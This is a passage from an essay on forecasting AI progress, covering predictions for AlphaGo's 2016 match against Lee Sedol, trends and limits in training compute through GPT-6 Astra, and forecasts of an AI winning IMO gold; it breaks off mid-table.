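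The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who had built a champion draughts program, also backed Lee Sedol. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, he pointed out that Deep Blue started beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 and needed another eight years to beat Kasparov. He thought AlphaGo might need only one or two years. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. She was at first shocked that anyone would challenge Lee Sedol, but changed her mind after hearing more about the program.

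*AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (Uberdude, 2016) was a poll on a Go players' forum. Of 113 voters, 71% picked Lee, 20% picked AlphaGo and 9% thought the match too close to call. The poll may overstate how many people expected AlphaGo to win before the match, because voting stayed open during it. The final count has twelve votes for the correct score of 4–1 to AlphaGo, but Uberdude congratulated only seven people on predicting it.

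Forecasters on the public sites were much more optimistic about AlphaGo. On 8 March, the day before the first game, the crowd forecast was 65% on Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus, and neither had moved much since early February. (Good Judgment Open now displays 98%, but that is the forecast from 12 March, when AlphaGo was leading 2–0.) An average does not show why people chose their numbers, so it is impossible to tell how many reasoned as WJK did.

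DeepMind gave two hints about its own view of AlphaGo's chances. In February its head, Demis Hassabis, told a scientific meeting that the Korean press gave AlphaGo a 5% chance of winning, but that DeepMind's "internal tests suggest something else," according to *The battle between man and machine* (Prieur, 2016). GeekWire similarly reported him saying that most Go players put the chance below 5%. DeepMind's February press pack gives the company's own estimate as 50:50, in one of the questions it expected from journalists. Hassabis was therefore claiming only that outsiders' estimates were far too low, not that AlphaGo would probably win.

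### From October to March

Jean-Pierre's forecast was about right for the October version. Kirby, another member of the Go forum, quoted ratings of 3,053 for Fan Hui and 3,533 for Lee. By the Elo formula, Fan Hui would win about one game in seventeen against Lee, so Jean-Pierre had judged the gap between them well. Counting the informal games, AlphaGo had won eight of its ten games against Fan Hui, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 points. That puts the October version near 3,290, with a 20% chance of winning any one game against Lee and a 6% chance of winning at least three of five. Ten games are a small sample, and AlphaGo won all five of the slower ones, so it may have been stronger than this estimate suggests. But forecasting 5% in February still meant assuming that five more months of work would add very little.

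In the week of the match, Kirby estimated how much AlphaGo had improved since October. Professionals who had studied the October games thought it would be a frightening opponent for Lee in another two years, so Kirby assumed that it would gain 480 points at a steady rate over that time. Five months at that rate came to 100 points, which Kirby added to Fan Hui's rating to get 3,150 to 3,200 for AlphaGo. That rating would give it a 1% or 2% chance of winning the match. Kirby warned that the calculation rested on many assumptions and that AlphaGo might already be the best player in the world.

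pookpooi had tried something similar in January, and got the opposite result. According to weak evidence from Hassabis's Go teacher, AlphaGo had played at about amateur 3-dan level in February 2015. pookpooi put it at 9-dan in October. That is six ranks in eight months, or nearly four more by March, which would make it about 13-dan and strong enough to beat Lee 5–0. If progress was levelling off, pookpooi guessed 11-dan and a match that could go either way. Another member replied that extrapolation was fun but not much more than that. A third objected that nobody knew whether AlphaGo had run on the same hardware on both dates.

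Both forecasters used a straight line, but Kirby took the slope from professionals' opinions about how long AlphaGo would need, so that forecast was expert judgement expressed as a trend. pookpooi used two estimates of the program's actual strength, although one was hearsay. DeepMind later said that the version that played in Seoul could give the October version three or four handicap stones and still win more than half of their games. pookpooi's steady rate implied a gain of about four stones. Getting so close from two data points was partly luck, and DeepMind cautioned that its ratings came from AlphaGo playing against itself, which can exaggerate progress.

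The day before the match, Brundage published a projection based on computing power. He took the relationship between GPUs and Elo rating from DeepMind's hardware study and extended it from two seconds per move to the equivalent of five minutes, which he considered closer to match conditions. This gave a rating near 3,500, about Lee's level. He assumed that extra computation would keep adding about as much strength as before. He acknowledged that this might be false, but argued that naive models often do better than no model.

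There was already some evidence against the assumption. pookpooi had noticed in DeepMind's paper that about 700 more CPUs and 100 more GPUs raised AlphaGo's rating only from 3,140 to 3,168, a gain of 28 points for 1.6 times the hardware. But five minutes is 150 times as long as two seconds, and even at this low rate a 150-fold increase adds about 300 points, bringing the rating to about 3,470.

The figure of five minutes per move is a bigger problem, because a player would use up two hours in 24 moves. One of the games in Seoul lasted 180 moves, 90 for each side, which leaves about 80 seconds per move, or 40 times the two seconds in the study. At the low rate, that would give AlphaGo a rating of about 3,390. If DeepMind's scale matches the one used for Lee, which is uncertain, AlphaGo would have a 17% chance of winning the match at 3,390 and a 41% chance at 3,500. Thinking during Lee's turns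 would help AlphaGo a little.

But these figures leave out most of what DeepMind was working on. Brundage expected significant improvements to the algorithms as well, since Hassabis had said that the team was improving AlphaGo in every way and had hired Fan Hui to help. Kierulf, in *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, suggested that DeepMind could train the value network on 100 million positions instead of 30 million, or add a library of openings. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance, without giving a number.

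### What DeepMind risked

Kierulf also considered DeepMind's decisions. He expected a much stronger program in March because Google had expressed confidence and had chosen both the opponent and the timing. The professional Lee Chang-ho made the same inference in DeepMind's press pack, saying he believed DeepMind had challenged Lee Sedol because it thought AlphaGo had a chance. Both accepted WJK's kind of argument but still predicted that Lee Sedol would win, because they gave more weight to what they had seen in the games.

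The strength of the argument depends on what DeepMind stood to lose. Let *B* be the value of a win to DeepMind, *C* the damage to its reputation from a loss, and *D* the value of the publicity whoever wins. If its chance of winning is *p*, the match is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* + *D*, so playing is better than not playing when

*p* > (*C* − *D*) / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose, with invented values, that a win is worth 10 to DeepMind, the damage from losing is 30 and the publicity from playing is worth 2. DeepMind should then play only if its chance of winning is above 70%, so a challenge would be strong evidence that it was confident. If the damage is 5 and the publicity is worth 4, the threshold falls to about 7%. If the publicity is worth as much as the damage, DeepMind should play whatever its chances, and the challenge is no evidence of AlphaGo's strength.

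The evidence is mixed on how much a loss would have hurt DeepMind. David Silver, one of the lead researchers, said that the team had "a lot of reputation riding on this bet" and would be very disappointed to lose. On the other hand, the press pack prepared DeepMind for journalists to say that Google would win either way, because the match would strengthen its position in AI, and to ask whether DeepMind would seek a rematch if it lost. DeepMind had also already beaten a professional and published the result in *Nature*, and a loss to one of the best players in history would not have undone that.

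Developers sometimes arrange public matches and lose them. A Good Judgment Open user recalled watching the poker program Claudico play four professionals the previous summer. The professionals finished ahead, though not by a statistically significant margin.

The prize is weak evidence at best that DeepMind expected to win. According to the press release, DeepMind would donate the $1 million to charity if AlphaGo won, so it would give up the money whatever the result and had no financial reason to offer less if it expected to lose. The sum was also tiny for Google. On the Go forum, in the thread where pookpooi posted, Uberdude called it "pocket change" and speculated that good publicity might add billions to Google's share value.

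WJK's better argument concerns the date of the match. DeepMind could probably have waited until May, when its program would have been stronger, and received nearly the same publicity, so choosing March suggests that it did not think it needed the extra time. But a publication schedule or Lee's calendar may have determined the date, and with Facebook also working on Go, DeepMind might have accepted a lower chance of winning to be first.

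### Combining the estimates

Suppose there was a 90% chance that DeepMind would schedule this match if AlphaGo was good enough to win, and a 15% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio of the announcement is then 6. These chances are realistic only if losing would hurt DeepMind and it could test fairly reliably whether AlphaGo could beat a player of Lee's strength. If a defeat would be good publicity, or other people's schedules largely determined the date, the chances might be 60% and 40%, for a ratio of 1.5.

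The table applies both ratios to several starting probabilities. The ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often companies issue challenges they expect to lose.

| Starting probability | With a ratio of 1.5 | With a ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Jean-Pierre's starting estimate) | 1.5% | 6% |
| 5% (his final forecast) | 7% | 24% |
| 41% (a rating of 3,500 against Lee's 3,533) | 51% | 81% |
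| 50% (an even match) | 60% | 86% |

Raising 5% to WJK's 25% takes a ratio of about 6. A ratio of 1.5 hardly changes Jean-Pierre's 5%, so he could reasonably read little into DeepMind's actions if he thought the company would gain from the match whether it won or lost. A ratio of about 3 seems more reasonable than either, because DeepMind could expect a lot of publicity and the prize cost little. That ratio raises 5% to 14% and 41% to 68%.

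The starting probability therefore mattered more than the argument about DeepMind's motives. For the announcement alone to move a forecaster from 5% to the crowd's 65%, DeepMind would have to be about 35 times as likely to issue the challenge if it was going to win as if it was going to lose. That would mean it almost never issues a challenge it is going to lose. The crowd must have started higher than Jean-Pierre, relied on other evidence, or both. The main disagreement was probably about how quickly AlphaGo was improving, and DeepMind's decisions were useful mainly as indirect evidence of that.

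### Evidence from the same tests

The March date, Hassabis's remark and the reported 50% probably all depended on the same internal tests, so counting them as three separate reasons to expect a win would be a mistake.

Suppose those tests look good in 90% of the cases where AlphaGo would beat Lee, and in 15% of the cases where it would lose. If good tests always lead to an early date and confident remarks, and bad tests lead to neither, then the date and the remarks each have a likelihood ratio of 6. Together they still have a ratio of 6, because anyone who knows the date can work out how the tests went. A forecaster who multiplied the two ratios would get 36, and would raise a 5% chance of an AlphaGo win to 65% when the correct answer is 24%.

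A company can set an early date for reasons other than good test results, and an executive can sound confident after poor ones. Suppose an early date follows good tests 80% of the time and bad tests 30% of the time, and that the same is true of confident remarks. Each then has a ratio of 2, and together they have a ratio of about 3.4, a little less than the 4 that multiplying would give. More interviews would add less and less, and the combined ratio could never go above 6, which is the ratio for the tests themselves.

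The 50% in the table raises the same problem. Someone who takes it from DeepMind's own reported estimate should not multiply the odds by 6 for the date, because DeepMind knew the date and everything that led to it when it made the estimate. If the report was accurate and DeepMind's judgement was good, the answer is 50%. Raising the 50% to 86% makes sense only if the 50% comes from another source, such as a rating projection.

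Brundage's projection is closer to independent evidence, because he made it from published data. He also mentioned Hassabis's apparent confidence, noting that Hassabis could compare the current AlphaGo with the October version. Using both was reasonable, though they overlap a little, because DeepMind had its hardware study before it announced the match and could have made the same projection.

The internal tests were also limited. They measured how much AlphaGo had improved on its earlier versions, but the strongest professional it had publicly beaten was a 2-dan. Hassabis admitted that Lee might win by finding a weakness the tests had missed. DeepMind knew much more than the public, but it did not know who would win.

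### The result and the scores

AlphaGo had won the first three games, and therefore the match, by 12 March (Morris, 2016, *Google's Go Computer Beats Top-Ranked Human*). Lee won the fourth game the next day, when AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves (Google, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). AlphaGo won the last game, for a final score of 4–1.

| Forecast | Chance given to AlphaGo | Brier score |
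|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open crowd, 8 March | 65% | 0.12 |
| Metaculus crowd, 8 March | 64% | 0.13 |
| DeepMind's reported expectation | 50% | 0.25 |
| The other superforecaster | 8% | 0.85 |
| Jean-Pierre | 5% | 0.90 |

The crowds did far better than the two superforecasters on this question, but one question is weak evidence about anyone's ability. Over many similar questions, forecasts of 65% get a better average Brier score than forecasts of 5% if the events happen more than 35% of the time, and a worse one if they happen less often. AlphaGo's win is compatible with either case. The win was 13 times as probable under a 65% forecast as under a 5% forecast, which is strong evidence against Jean-Pierre's forecast. It is much weaker evidence against his general skill, since he had earned the title of superforecaster through his forecasts on many other questions.

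After AlphaGo had won two games, Metaculus asked another question, *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, and the crowd gave him a 25% chance. Lee won game four, which gave the forecast a Brier score of 0.56. That one score is little evidence that the crowd had become much worse at forecasting in less than a week. A record over many questions is more informative, and such records are often less impressive than one good call. Brundage, whose optimism about the match proved correct, later scored 0.22 across a set of his AI forecasts, only slightly better than if he had always said 50%.

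The five games are not five separate tests either, because a forecaster who underestimated AlphaGo's strength was wrong about all of them for the same reason. This also affects how to estimate its chance of winning the match from its chance of winning one game. Kirby reported that Lee, in an interview, gave himself about an 80% chance in each game. If AlphaGo's chance really was 20% every time, it would win the match only 6% of the time. But suppose there was a 20% chance that it had become far stronger than Lee and would win nearly every game, and an 80% chance that it was still too weak to win any. Its chance would then be about 20% both in a single game and in the match. Nobody outside DeepMind knew how strong AlphaGo was, so even someone who accepted Lee's figure should have put its chance of winning the match above 6%.

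The result also does not show which method was better. WJK's inference from the date pointed in the right direction, but so did pookpooi's extrapolation, which ignored DeepMind's motives. Kirby's extrapolation, the chess comparison and Kim's analysis of the games all pointed in the wrong direction. The successful forecasts all allowed for rapid improvement after October.

### Did superforecasters give AlphaGo 20%?

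Yudkowsky recalled in 2021 that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee. He said he had bet with them and changed his views when they lost. In the discussion published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano told him he was still overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been.

Anyone could take part on either site, so the crowd forecasts of 65% and 64% do not support one reader's argument that people should trust superforecasters more. Yudkowsky linked to a comment on Good Judgment Open to show that superforecasters in particular had given lower forecasts.

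The surviving comments partly support him. Jean-Pierre and the other superforecaster gave 5% and 8%, well below the 20% he remembered. But WJK had questioned them because their forecasts were so low, so they are a poor sample. On Metaculus, a fairly large group had answered 20%, while more than 80% of forecasters had gone higher. Nobody in the discussion gave an average for superforecasters alone, so his claim remains unproven.

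He may also have been thinking of the separate Metaculus question that stood at about 20% before the news about Fan Hui. Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on 22 December 2015, five weeks before that news, and its crowd forecast finished at 90%. Beating any professional is also a much easier milestone than beating Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky was not alone in remembering AlphaGo as a shock. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a blog post on prediction markets, called it one of the more unexpected events in AI and pointed to Metaculus for evidence.

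How well the forecasters did depends on when they held the 20% estimate. The records of both crowds fit the view that they held it only in December, when they had no evidence that anyone was close, and changed their minds quickly once DeepMind published. If they had still held it in February, they would have barely reacted to seeing AlphaGo beat a professional, reading the paper and learning of DeepMind's challenge. Most forecasters were surprised that DeepMind had already made a serious attempt in secret and that it had worked so well.

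## Training compute: a trend that depends on company budgets

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Go was hard to forecast partly because outsiders couldn't see how much effort DeepMind was making. Training compute measures one part of a developer's effort, and outsiders can often estimate it from what the developer publishes. The trend in training compute therefore largely reflects how much companies decided to spend.

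In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gave the main reasons for tracking training compute. AI advances through better algorithms, more data and more compute, and compute is the easiest of the three to measure. In many fields, more compute also improves performance fairly predictably, so a forecaster might hope to estimate future ability from future compute.

### A 300,000-fold increase

OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Where a paper described a model in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their top speed, the days of training and the share of top speed they probably achieved, usually a third. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, trained for five or six days on two GPUs with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s each.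 The second method gives 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33, or about 0.0057 petaflop/s-days, and a direct count gives 0.0054.

AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught version of AlphaGo from 2017, used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days. By then, the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold in roughly six years. OpenAI first put the doubling time at 3.5 months and later changed it to 3.4. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes the original figure. Doubling every 18 months, as in Moore's law, would have produced only a 12-fold increase.

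OpenAI later added data back to 1959, which showed a doubling time of about two years until 2012. A forecaster who extended that trend in 2012, just before the new one began, would have expected eightfold growth over the next six years, which was far too low.

OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. It acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the growth, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder, told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for another five years.

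### Carey's affordability argument

Two months after OpenAI published its analysis, Carey (2018) calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long anyone could afford to keep up with the trend. The calculation requires the growth rate of spending, the cost of the largest current project and the most that anyone would pay for one.

At a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years. Compute per dollar was improving much more slowly, by a factor of ten every 4 years on the long-run trend and every 12 years on the recent one. Spending had to make up the difference. If compute grows tenfold every *a* years and its price falls tenfold every *b* years, spending grows tenfold every

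1 / (1/*a* − 1/*b*) years.

With *a* = 0.97 and *b* between 4 and 12, that is every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Carey got 1.1 to 1.4 years because his formula uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year, when it is the number of years per tenfold increase.

For the starting cost, Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including experiments before the final run. DeepMind's head had said the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too. Carey also priced the final run at public cloud rates, got $35 million, and divided by ten because Google's own costs were probably far lower.

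He set two ceilings on spending for one experiment. For a company, the ceiling was $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. For the US government, it was $200 billion, or about 1% of GDP in 2018, the share spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. Getting from $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 tenfold increases, and getting to $200 billion takes 4.3.

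| Most that anyone would pay | Carey's limit | Date, from July 2018 | Limit with the slip corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (a company) | 3.7 to 4.6 years | early 2022 to early 2023 | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| $200 billion (the US government) | 4.9 to 6.0 years | mid-2023 to mid-2024 | 4.5 to 5.5 years |

If new kinds of chip made compute a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last another three or four years, so Carey set an outer limit of ten years. He called Brockman's forecast bold because he estimated that companies would drop out before the five years were over. He also stressed that these were upper bounds, and that the trend might end sooner if AI research was less profitable than expected.

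Rough estimates of company budgets are enough for this argument. Because spending was growing about tenfold a year, a spending ceiling set ten times too low would put the end of the trend only a little over a year too early.

### What happened after 2018

The trend ended before it reached Carey's limits. The largest known training run of 2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used no more than about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on the trend would have taken several hundred times as much as AlphaGo Zero. No company was close to spending $20 billion, so that ceiling cannot explain the pause. In hindsight, AlphaGo Zero was an outlier. DeepMind had been willing to spend an unusual amount on Go, and nobody immediately wanted to spend hundreds of times more on something else.

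Growth resumed at a slower rate. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the doubling time as 5.2 months. The rate in OpenAI's 2018 analysis was nearly elevenfold a year. Over five years, the slower rate multiplies compute by about 3,000 and the faster one by about 145,000.

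Brockman's forecast failed, as Grok 4's training compute shows. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 3,100 times as many as AlphaGo Zero's. On the 2018 trend, compute would have grown that much in about three and a half years, but it took nearly eight. A run still on the trend in July 2025 would have used about 30,000 times as much compute as Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training cost about $500 million, so at the same price per operation the larger run would have cost around $16 trillion, more than any plausible budget.

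Carey was also right about where the growth came from. He estimated that the final AlphaGo Zero run alone cost about $3 million. Spending rose 167-fold from $3 million to $500 million, and cheaper compute accounts for the remaining factor of about 19. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for almost two-thirds of the growth between the two runs. The price of an operation fell tenfold about every six years, within Carey's range of 4 to 12 years.

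### Is this just another extrapolation?

One could object that Carey replaced one extrapolation with two others, of chip prices and budgets. This is true of prices, since he assumed that the price of compute would keep falling at a rate between the recent and long-run trends. It did fall at such a rate.

He estimated budgets by asking what the largest companies and the richest government could pay, rather than by fitting a line to past spending. His small reference class was their research budgets and the Manhattan Project. This is a very simple developer model, which covers what organisations can do but not what they will want to do. It was enough to show that the trend had to end within about a decade, but it couldn't have predicted the pause after AlphaGo Zero, which depended on what developers wanted.

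The budget assumption is now the most outdated. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, Anthropic would spend about $20 billion in six months, though this includes the compute for experiments and for running models for customers.

We can repeat Carey's calculation for the current trend, starting from a cost of $500 million in July 2025 and assuming that compute grows fivefold a year. With Carey's range for prices, the cost of the largest run would reach a ceiling of $20 billion between early 2028 and early 2029, or a ceiling of $200 billion between late 2029 and spring 2031. Because the trend is slower than in 2018, a tenfold error in the ceiling now shifts the date by about two years instead of one, so forecasters need to know more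 about budgets.

Chip supply may be a firmer limit than money. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Training compute is growing 5-fold a year, so if both rates hold, the largest run's share of new chip capacity will double every year. If the largest run needed 3% of one year's new capacity, the largest run five years later would need nearly all of that year's. Chip production could grow faster, but Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

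Developers have also been getting more compute out of each chip by training for longer. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argued that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. If the trend continues, developers will reach that length around 2027. If they then stopped lengthening runs and changed nothing else, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. They could make up the difference by buying more chips, but that again depends on their budgets.

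### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each new whole-numbered generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the pattern. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI had published neither figure.

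Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers train it further on particular tasks, often by having it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. Until recently, developers used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training techniques that taught models to reason at length before answering. With these techniques, a developer could cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance.

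Epoch AI illustrates this with rough costs. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training produce an equally good model. The saving depends on the benchmark, and data on it are limited.

This explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but the more efficient method could also have produced a much better model with the old amount of compute. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had too little time to do this. Post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, more computing power for each one and more problems to train on than OpenAI had ready. Anthropic's models had been better than OpenAI's at programming, and people had expected something called GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model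 and released that model.

The account is plausible, but Epoch AI wrote it a month after GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI also treats OpenAI as a rational actor, in Allison's sense, and infers the company's reasons from its choice. It mentions that OpenAI may also have chosen a smaller model because it is cheaper to run for customers, but doesn't know how much this mattered. Someone in early 2025 could have known about the new techniques and the competition, but would still have had to guess how OpenAI would respond.

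OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI figures based on press reports of OpenAI's projections. Most of that money goes to experiments, but training compute usually counts only the final run. A forecaster who looked only at GPT-5's smaller run would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was cutting back on research.

### Input trends and capability trends

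Training compute is an input, so its trend can break while the capability trend continues. This can happen when a developer finds a way to reach the same ability with less training compute. GPT-5 was a new state-of-the-art model despite its smaller training run, and the best score on Epoch AI's index of general capability has kept rising by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared.

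This had happened before, on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that DeepMind's AlphaZero matched its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, a year later with an eighth of the compute. In translation, a new type of network needed 1/61 as much compute as one from three years earlier. If *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, a model's ability depends roughly on *C* × *A*. If a developer halves *C* while *A* grows tenfold, *C* × *A* still grows fivefold.

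More compute can also improve a model disappointingly little. Transformer quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI was alarmed to find GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. More generally, the best models were often not the largest. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas the largest training runs would have grown more than fiftyfold over the same period at a rate of fivefold a year.

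Forecasting ability from compute therefore also requires forecasting efficiency. Carey tried to link the two by calculating the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, reasoning that an algorithm as efficient as the brain could learn what an adult knows with that much compute. His median estimate was 7 million petaflop/s-days, or about 6 × 10^26 operations, which the 2018 trend would have reached by early 2022. Grok 4 came close to that amount in 2025. But published estimates of the brain's computation differ so much that the threshold could be as low as 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed, or as high as 7 × 10^13. Because the range is so wide, even a perfect forecast of training compute would have been little help in predicting when AI would match an adult.

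### Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6

In the same September 2025 article, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Developers had been scaling up post-training quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months. They can afford this while post-training costs 1% as much as pre-training, but after eight months at that rate the two cost the same, and any further increase needs a much larger total budget. OpenAI was also about to receive a lot of new hardware. Epoch AI acknowledged that a shortage of good training data or other problems might prevent the increase.

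OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the model's training run its largest ever and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Brockman called it OpenAI's first run on that many GPUs. Epoch AI was right if "largest" refers to compute, but if it refers only to the number of chips, we would also need to know how long they ran to tell.

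Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a training time of 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, but no source for the training time. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have a top speed of roughly 2.5 petaflop/s at a precision common in training. By OpenAI's 2018 method, 100,000 of them running at a third of that speed would perform between 6 and 9 × 10^26 operations in 90 to 120 days, somewhat more than Grok 4 needed. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 took slightly less compute to train than Grok 4, so Astra probably used more than GPT-4.5 unless its run was much shorter than reported. Epoch AI's forecast looks correct, but it can't receive a Brier score because it didn't include a probability.

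Epoch AI also expected training compute to return to its earlier growth rate, but the evidence for that is weaker. If compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest training run in September 2026 would use about 3 × 10^27 operations, four or five times the rough estimate for Astra. If Astra's training used faster, lower-precision arithmetic, the estimate could double, but it would still be below that. Another developer may have trained a larger model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next step to involve 400,000 GPUs, but Infobae reports no date for it.

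Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5 that OpenAI released under a lower number. If OpenAI saves whole numbers for its most impressive models, a prediction that GPT-6 will be large is also partly a prediction about which model OpenAI will call GPT-6. Forecasting the largest training run by a fixed date, whatever the model is called, would avoid this problem.

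## Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad: would anyone try?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2021, forecasters had years of data on training compute to extend, but almost no record of AI systems attempting olympiad problems, and laboratories had invested little in programs that prove theorems. To predict when an AI would first win gold, forecasters had to judge how hard the problems would be for a machine and whether a laboratory would make a serious attempt.

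### What counted as gold

Contestants have 4.5 hours on each of two days to solve three problems. They write proofs, and human graders score each out of 7, for a maximum of 42. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), about 8% of contestants win gold. Four complete solutions were enough in three of the previous ten contests, and the other seven required five. The gold threshold depends only on how well the human contestants do, so an AI system benefits from problems that are hard for people but easy for machines.

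Forecasters predicted different events. A target called the IMO Grand Challenge required the developer to open-source the AI before the contest began, and Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was also about an open-source system. Yudkowsky called this condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and predicted only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

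Christiano did not care about open-sourcing either, but he required the AI to be built before the contest. He later gave detailed rules in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the disagreement. The AI had to finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours, submit one proof per problem and earn its medal without partial credit. The developer could not adjust it after seeing the problems. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He said he would have given a probability of 10% instead of 8% if companies had had until the end of 2025 to attempt that year's problems.

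### Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16%

The disagreement began in November 2021, in the same debate as their argument about AlphaGo. At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave the Grand Challenge about an 8% chance of being won by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this was too low and doubled it to at least 16%. He said he would need to look into the subject before going higher. So he based his number on the Metaculus forecast rather than on a trend or a model of what laboratories would do.

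Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold at 4%. He then went through ten past olympiads, asking whether a very impressive theorem prover could have won gold in each. Gold seemed unlikely to him in four, tough but possible in four, and easier to imagine in two. He raised his estimate to 8%, although no AI system had improved since his first estimate. He gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025.

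This was mainly an estimate of difficulty, but he also considered what developers would do. He expected that if DeepMind or OpenAI tried seriously, it would get an honourable mention and perhaps a bronze medal. He thought the publicity might then persuade someone to make a larger effort. This is a simple model of what developers would do, but he never estimated the probability of a serious attempt, so nobody can split his 8% into the chance of an attempt and the chance that an attempt would succeed.

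Christiano published the final predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022, by which time OpenAI had built a theorem prover that had solved two olympiad problems. He wrote that the outcome would reveal little about extrapolation, "since we have ~no trend to extrapolate", but that a gold medal would be significant evidence that the arrival of powerful AI depends on engineering effort and social factors, and less on steadily scaling up models.

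Yudkowsky and Christiano staked their credibility on the question, but no money. Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal a 16% probability and Christiano gave it 8%, so a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2, or one "bit" of evidence. Someone who had trusted them equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won gold, the ratio in Christiano's favour would be 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano added that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable to change one's mind much less.

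One commenter on the post, a former IMO silver medallist, thought Christiano's forecasts for winning gold and for solving the hardest problem were too close together. Geometry problems were already within reach of machines, and some contests had other problems that suited a specialised program. The commenter argued that in 2015 such a program might have scored 35 points without coming close to solving the sixth problem, which was in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In 2025, AI systems scored 35 points and failed to solve a combinatorics problem.

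### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters and experts when an AI would win gold. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave the 2025 result a 2.3% chance and experts in the field gave it 8.6%.

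The institute's summary does not include the superforecasters' reasons. Some might have thought that the problems were too hard, that laboratories would not be interested, or that a company would keep its result secret. The published percentages cannot show how much weight anyone gave to benchmark progress.

### Several ways to get 8%

If there is a 40% chance that someone makes a serious attempt, and a 20% chance that such an attempt succeeds, the chance of gold is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. If we learn that an attempt is under way, the chance rises to 20%. The table shows two other ways to reach the same forecast. All the numbers are illustrative.

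| Chance of a serious attempt | Chance of success if someone tries | Forecast for gold | Forecast once an attempt is known |
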